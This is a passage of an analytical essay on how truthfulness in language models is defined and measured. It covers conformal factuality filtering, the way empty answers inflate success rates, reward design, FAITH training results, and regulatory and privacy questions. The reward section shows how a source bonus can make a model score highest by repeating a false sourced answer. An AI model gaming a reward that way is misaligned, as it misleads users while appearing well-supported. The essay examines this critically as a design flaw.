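Entropy did better than length at every budget, but the comparison put length at a disadvantage because the researchers had balanced the lengths of correct and incorrect replies within each category. For citations, entropy's usual relationship to correctness was reversed, since the models wrote invented references fluently. Entropy also can't distinguish the two Yamamoto worlds if the model receives the same input in both, because entropy and the answer depend on the same probabilities.

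Evidence from stronger models suggests that their confidence is not inverted. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence in separate claims. Removing the claims it rated lowest made its answers more reliable while losing a reasonable amount of detail, which would be hard to explain if it were generally more confident in its false claims than in its true ones. In the 2026 tests by Kalai and colleagues, frontier models also abstained more when they needed to be surer of an answer. Those experiments used different questions, so they don't refute the result for small models, but they make it unlikely that inverted confidence is a general property of language models.

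### Removing claims until the rest have support

Mohri and Hashimoto used these confidence scores in a method called conformal factuality. It removes doubtful claims from an answer until the remaining claims have support with a probability that the user chooses. The procedure is:

1. Collect n example questions and have the model answer them.
2. Split each answer into claims and give every claim a confidence score.
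3. Check which claims a reference text supports.
4. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that leaves only supported claims and would still do so if raised.
5. Sort these n cut-offs and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
6. Remove every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

For example, an answer about the Sydney Harbour Bridge might contain these claims:

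| Claim | Score | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a steel arch | 0.95 | Yes |
| It opened in 1932 | 0.85 | Yes |
| The arch spans 530 metres | 0.60 | No, the reference gives 503 |
| Dorman Long built it | 0.40 | Yes |

The cut-off for this answer has to be just above 0.60 to remove the wrong length, but that also removes the correct name of the builder, which has a lower score.

With n = 99 example answers and an error rate of α = 10%, the method uses the 90th smallest cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If new questions are of the same kind as the examples, the cut-off that a new answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among the 99 example cut-offs. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, so every remaining claim has support. The general theorem puts the probability of this between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 90% to 91% here,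 and it is exactly 90% when there are no ties.

The promise covers whole answers, so a single unsupported claim makes an answer fail. The 90% target is also an average over questions, so a system could meet it by succeeding on 99% of easy questions and 81% of equally common hard ones.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, the method raised the share of answers with no errors from about 25% to 80% and kept roughly half of the claims. For questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the method removed his date of birth but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

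#### A guarantee about the reference

The method guarantees a relation between an answer and a reference. Mohri and Hashimoto call an answer correct if the reference entails it, and the reference can be Wikipedia or everything Google can find. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the condition so that a set of true claims must entail the answer. In theory, the method then guarantees truth, but a tester still has to find out which claims are true.

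If the reference gives 1923 for the bridge, the procedure treats that year as correct and may keep it. Suppose 90% of answers contain only supported claims, but 5% of all answers contain a supported claim that is false. The share of answers with only true claims could then be as low as 85%. More examples would not help, because they would contain the same errors.

An answer with no claims also passes, since it contains nothing for the reference to support. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how much this can matter when the method is applied to Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The last column, calculated from the published figures, counts empty answers as successes.

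| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among non-empty answers | Success rate with empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| 85% | 72% | 53% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| 92.5% | 45% | 26% | 87% | 94% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 89% | 98% |

At the 95% target, the system met its goal only because almost four in five answers were empty. Of the non-empty answers, 11% still contained an unsupported claim. The share of remaining claims that were supported fell slightly, from 90% at the lowest target to 87% at the highest. The confidence scores were therefore poor at identifying the best claims, and a stricter target mostly produced more empty answers.

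*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same loss of useful content across several model families. It recommends reporting how many answers are non-empty and whether enough correct information remains to answer the question. It also found that the guarantee no longer holds when new questions differ from the examples used to set the cut-off, or when misleading material appears in the input. For instance, a cut-off chosen on biographies of famous people may be too low for biographies of obscure people.

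They assumed in their experiments that the system always receives a reference containing the answer. A real search engine may not return one, so a system that has to find its own sources could do worse.

### Rewarding several properties at once

Developers can also try to build these properties into the model during training. If they combine them in a single reward, they have to decide how much each is worth. Suppose a true answer earns 1 point, a false one loses 1, an abstention earns 0, and a supporting source adds w points. With the faulty page, the possible replies about the bridge score:

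- "1932" without a source: 1
- "1923" with the page: w − 1
- "I don't know": 0

If w is above 2, the false answer, "1923", scores highest. If w is between 1 and 2, a model that has learned the correct year should answer "1932", but one whose only source is the page scores higher by repeating "1923" than by abstaining. If the grader takes the correct year from the same page, "1923" scores highest for any positive w.

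*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward for correctness and confidence with a separate retrieval step. It asks a model each training question six times, then classes the model as having the knowledge if at least one answer is right, and as "honest" if all six mean the same thing. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times is therefore honest but ignorant, which fits someone who sincerely believes a falsehood. But a model that varies its answers may just be unsure, and calling that "dishonest" is misleading.

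The reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty of 1 or 2 points for the model's state of knowledge. As the formula stands, every reply to the same question gets the same bonus or penalty, so this part of the reward can't directly favour an honest abstention over a wrong guess.

After this training, a separate model reads three retrieved passages from Wikipedia and corrects the answer where necessary. Dong and colleagues compared the complete system with methods from 2025, including UAlign, Context-DPO and InFact. UAlign trains models with numerical estimates of their uncertainty, Context-DPO trains them to keep to the documents they are given, and InFact is meant to make answers more informative.

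In the results below, precision is the share of questions within the model's knowledge that it answers correctly. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that are either within its knowledge and answered correctly, or outside its knowledge and declined. The figures are averages over three question sets for Llama3-8B. They are recalculated from the results for each set because the published averages in the last two rows don't match those results.

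| Method | Precision | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on correct answers only | 61.5% | 38.2% |
| UAlign | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| Context-DPO | 71.3% | 44.0% |
| InFact | 71.3% | 44.0% |
| FAITH, before the reward and retrieval | 72.3% | 44.5% |
| FAITH with the reward | 73.7% | 45.3% |
| FAITH with the reward and retrieval | 74.3% | 46.1% |

Most of FAITH's improvement over ordinary training came from training the model on examples that described its state of knowledge in words, before the reward was introduced. The reward and retrieval each added a little more.

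The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. On WebQuestions, which the researchers hadn't used for training, the reward raised the precision of another model, Mistral-7B, from 52.0% to 55.5% but lowered its truthfulness from 41.8% to 38.7%. Retrieval then raised precision to 58.0% and truthfulness to 40.4%, which was still below the original 41.8%. On science questions, retrieval lowered Mistral's precision from 83.7% to 81.4%.

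These results don't show that a developer can maximise truth, support and abstention together. The truthfulness score combines correct answers with correct refusals, and the main results don't measure whether the passages support the answers. A model could improve on both scores while its source support stayed the same or got worse. The experiments also used small models and short factual questions.

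### What official aims leave open

Companies and governments often state an aim without saying which of these properties they mean. xAI describes its goal as "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and a US executive order of July 2025 includes a "truth-seeking" principle. Taken literally, "truth-seeking" describes an effort, like accuracy in Bernard Williams's sense, so a system could seek the truth and still be wrong. To apply the phrase, a tester has to choose whether to count true statements, check sources or compare the system's statements with its beliefs. xAI tests Grok's honesty with MASK, but a good score is little evidence of how often Grok is right.

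Data protection regulators tend to use the word "accuracy", which also has more than one meaning. Guidance from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes two. Accuracy in data protection law concerns whether information about a particular person is correct, while statistical accuracy concerns how often a system's outputs are correct.

The difference matters to anyone a chatbot makes false claims about. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. A system could have excellent statistical accuracy and still produce that answer.

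Li and colleagues report that the UK regulator's consultation on generative AI covered the accuracy of both training data and outputs. Sweden's regulator presents retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review as ways to meet the legal duty of accuracy. Two companies could both follow this advice and build very different systems, because retrieval can give an answer a source, while a threshold can stop the system from answering.

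Li and colleagues also warn that better accuracy could increase harm by making users too trusting. This can happen, but only if users check answers much less often. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the share of answers its users check falls from 60% to 10%. If every check catches the error, undetected errors rise from 4% to 4.5% of answers. If users still checked 30%, undetected errors would fall to 3.5%. The paper's argument is conceptual, so how often this happens remains an empirical question.

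Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, object that developers reduce truth to agreement with a "ground truth" dataset. They propose that companies have a legal duty to limit what they call careless speech, meaning confident answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias. The duty would also require companies to emphasise plural and representative sources. This requirement goes beyond making each statement true and supported, because a set of true, well-sourced statements can still represent only one side of a subject.

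*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, likewise says that trustworthy systems should have several properties together. They should be demonstrably competent, open to being proved wrong and virtuous in how they handle knowledge, with technical records of where information came from. This framework separates these demands more clearly than a phrase like "truth-seeking" does, but a developer would still have to decide what to do when they conflict.

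### Including neglected records

Zhavoronkov and colleagues count inclusivity as part of truthfulness because AI systems may overlook people and work that have little presence online. They cite an analysis of 496,665 biomedical articles from 1966 to 2015 in PubMed, a database of medical research. Only 40% had a DOI, a permanent identifier for finding and citing a paper. The share was 46% to 57% in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom but close to zero in Russia, Ukraine and Thailand.

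The figures show an inequality, but they are weaker evidence that the work is disappearing. All the articles were in PubMed, so a system that searches PubMed could still find the ones without a DOI.

Leaving out a scientist's work mainly reduces coverage, because the system can't answer questions about that work. The omission doesn't by itself make any statement false, but it can lead to false generalisations. For example, a system given only American and British papers on a disease may wrongly claim that nobody else studied it. So inclusion affects truth without guaranteeing it, and a system can be accurate while covering only a narrow range of subjects.

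Adding records to a model's training text could produce more errors. Suppose a developer adds the private histories of a million people, and most of the facts appear only once. Kalai and colleagues' argument implies that a base model would then have to guess many similar facts about other people. A searchable archive would be a better place for the records, because the system could look up the relevant document and show it to the reader.

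### Whether remembering should outweigh erasure

Zhavoronkov and colleagues go further and argue that the collective right to be remembered should take precedence over individual claims to erasure. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people have even accurate personal data erased in several circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or has no other legal basis for processing it after the person withdraws consent.

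Deleting information from a trained model is difficult because the information is spread across the parameters. Zhavoronkov and colleagues say that current methods are expensive and imperfect, and can damage the model's other abilities. They compare removal to a "lobotomy". They also want developers to preserve the whole digital legacy of people who have died and build it into foundation models.

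The paper's strongest argument is that selective deletion could distort history. If powerful people could remove accurate but embarrassing records, a system would give later generations a flattering picture of them, possibly without making a false statement. But the GDPR already has exceptions for freedom of expression and historical research, as the paper acknowledges. Giving remembering general priority would matter most where those exceptions don't apply, such as when a private person withdraws consent for a company to use old data about them. The public usually gains the least from keeping records of that kind.

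Privacy also conflicts less with truthfulness than the paper suggests. If a system declines to discuss a private person, it covers less but says nothing false. Zhavoronkov and colleagues regard abstention as essential when a model has no reliable answer. Refusing to discuss the Norwegian man would have been more private and more truthful than inventing murders.

Personal records are technically hard to delete from a model's parameters, which is a good reason to keep them out. An archive can preserve a document, show where it came from and remove it if the law requires. Using archives would not settle every case, since historians and the people they write about may still disagree over a particular record, and trained models may already contain copies. But it lets society keep many neglected records without making them impossible to erase.

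The problem also remains after someone dies. Their own privacy interests may fade, but their emails and photographs often reveal things about living relatives and friends. Zhavoronkov and colleagues also write that remembrance should not mean "the perpetuation of all data", which is hard to reconcile with preserving every dead person's entire digital legacy. If developers should keep only meaningful contributions, someone has to decide which are meaningful, and the people in the records have a reasonable claim to take part.
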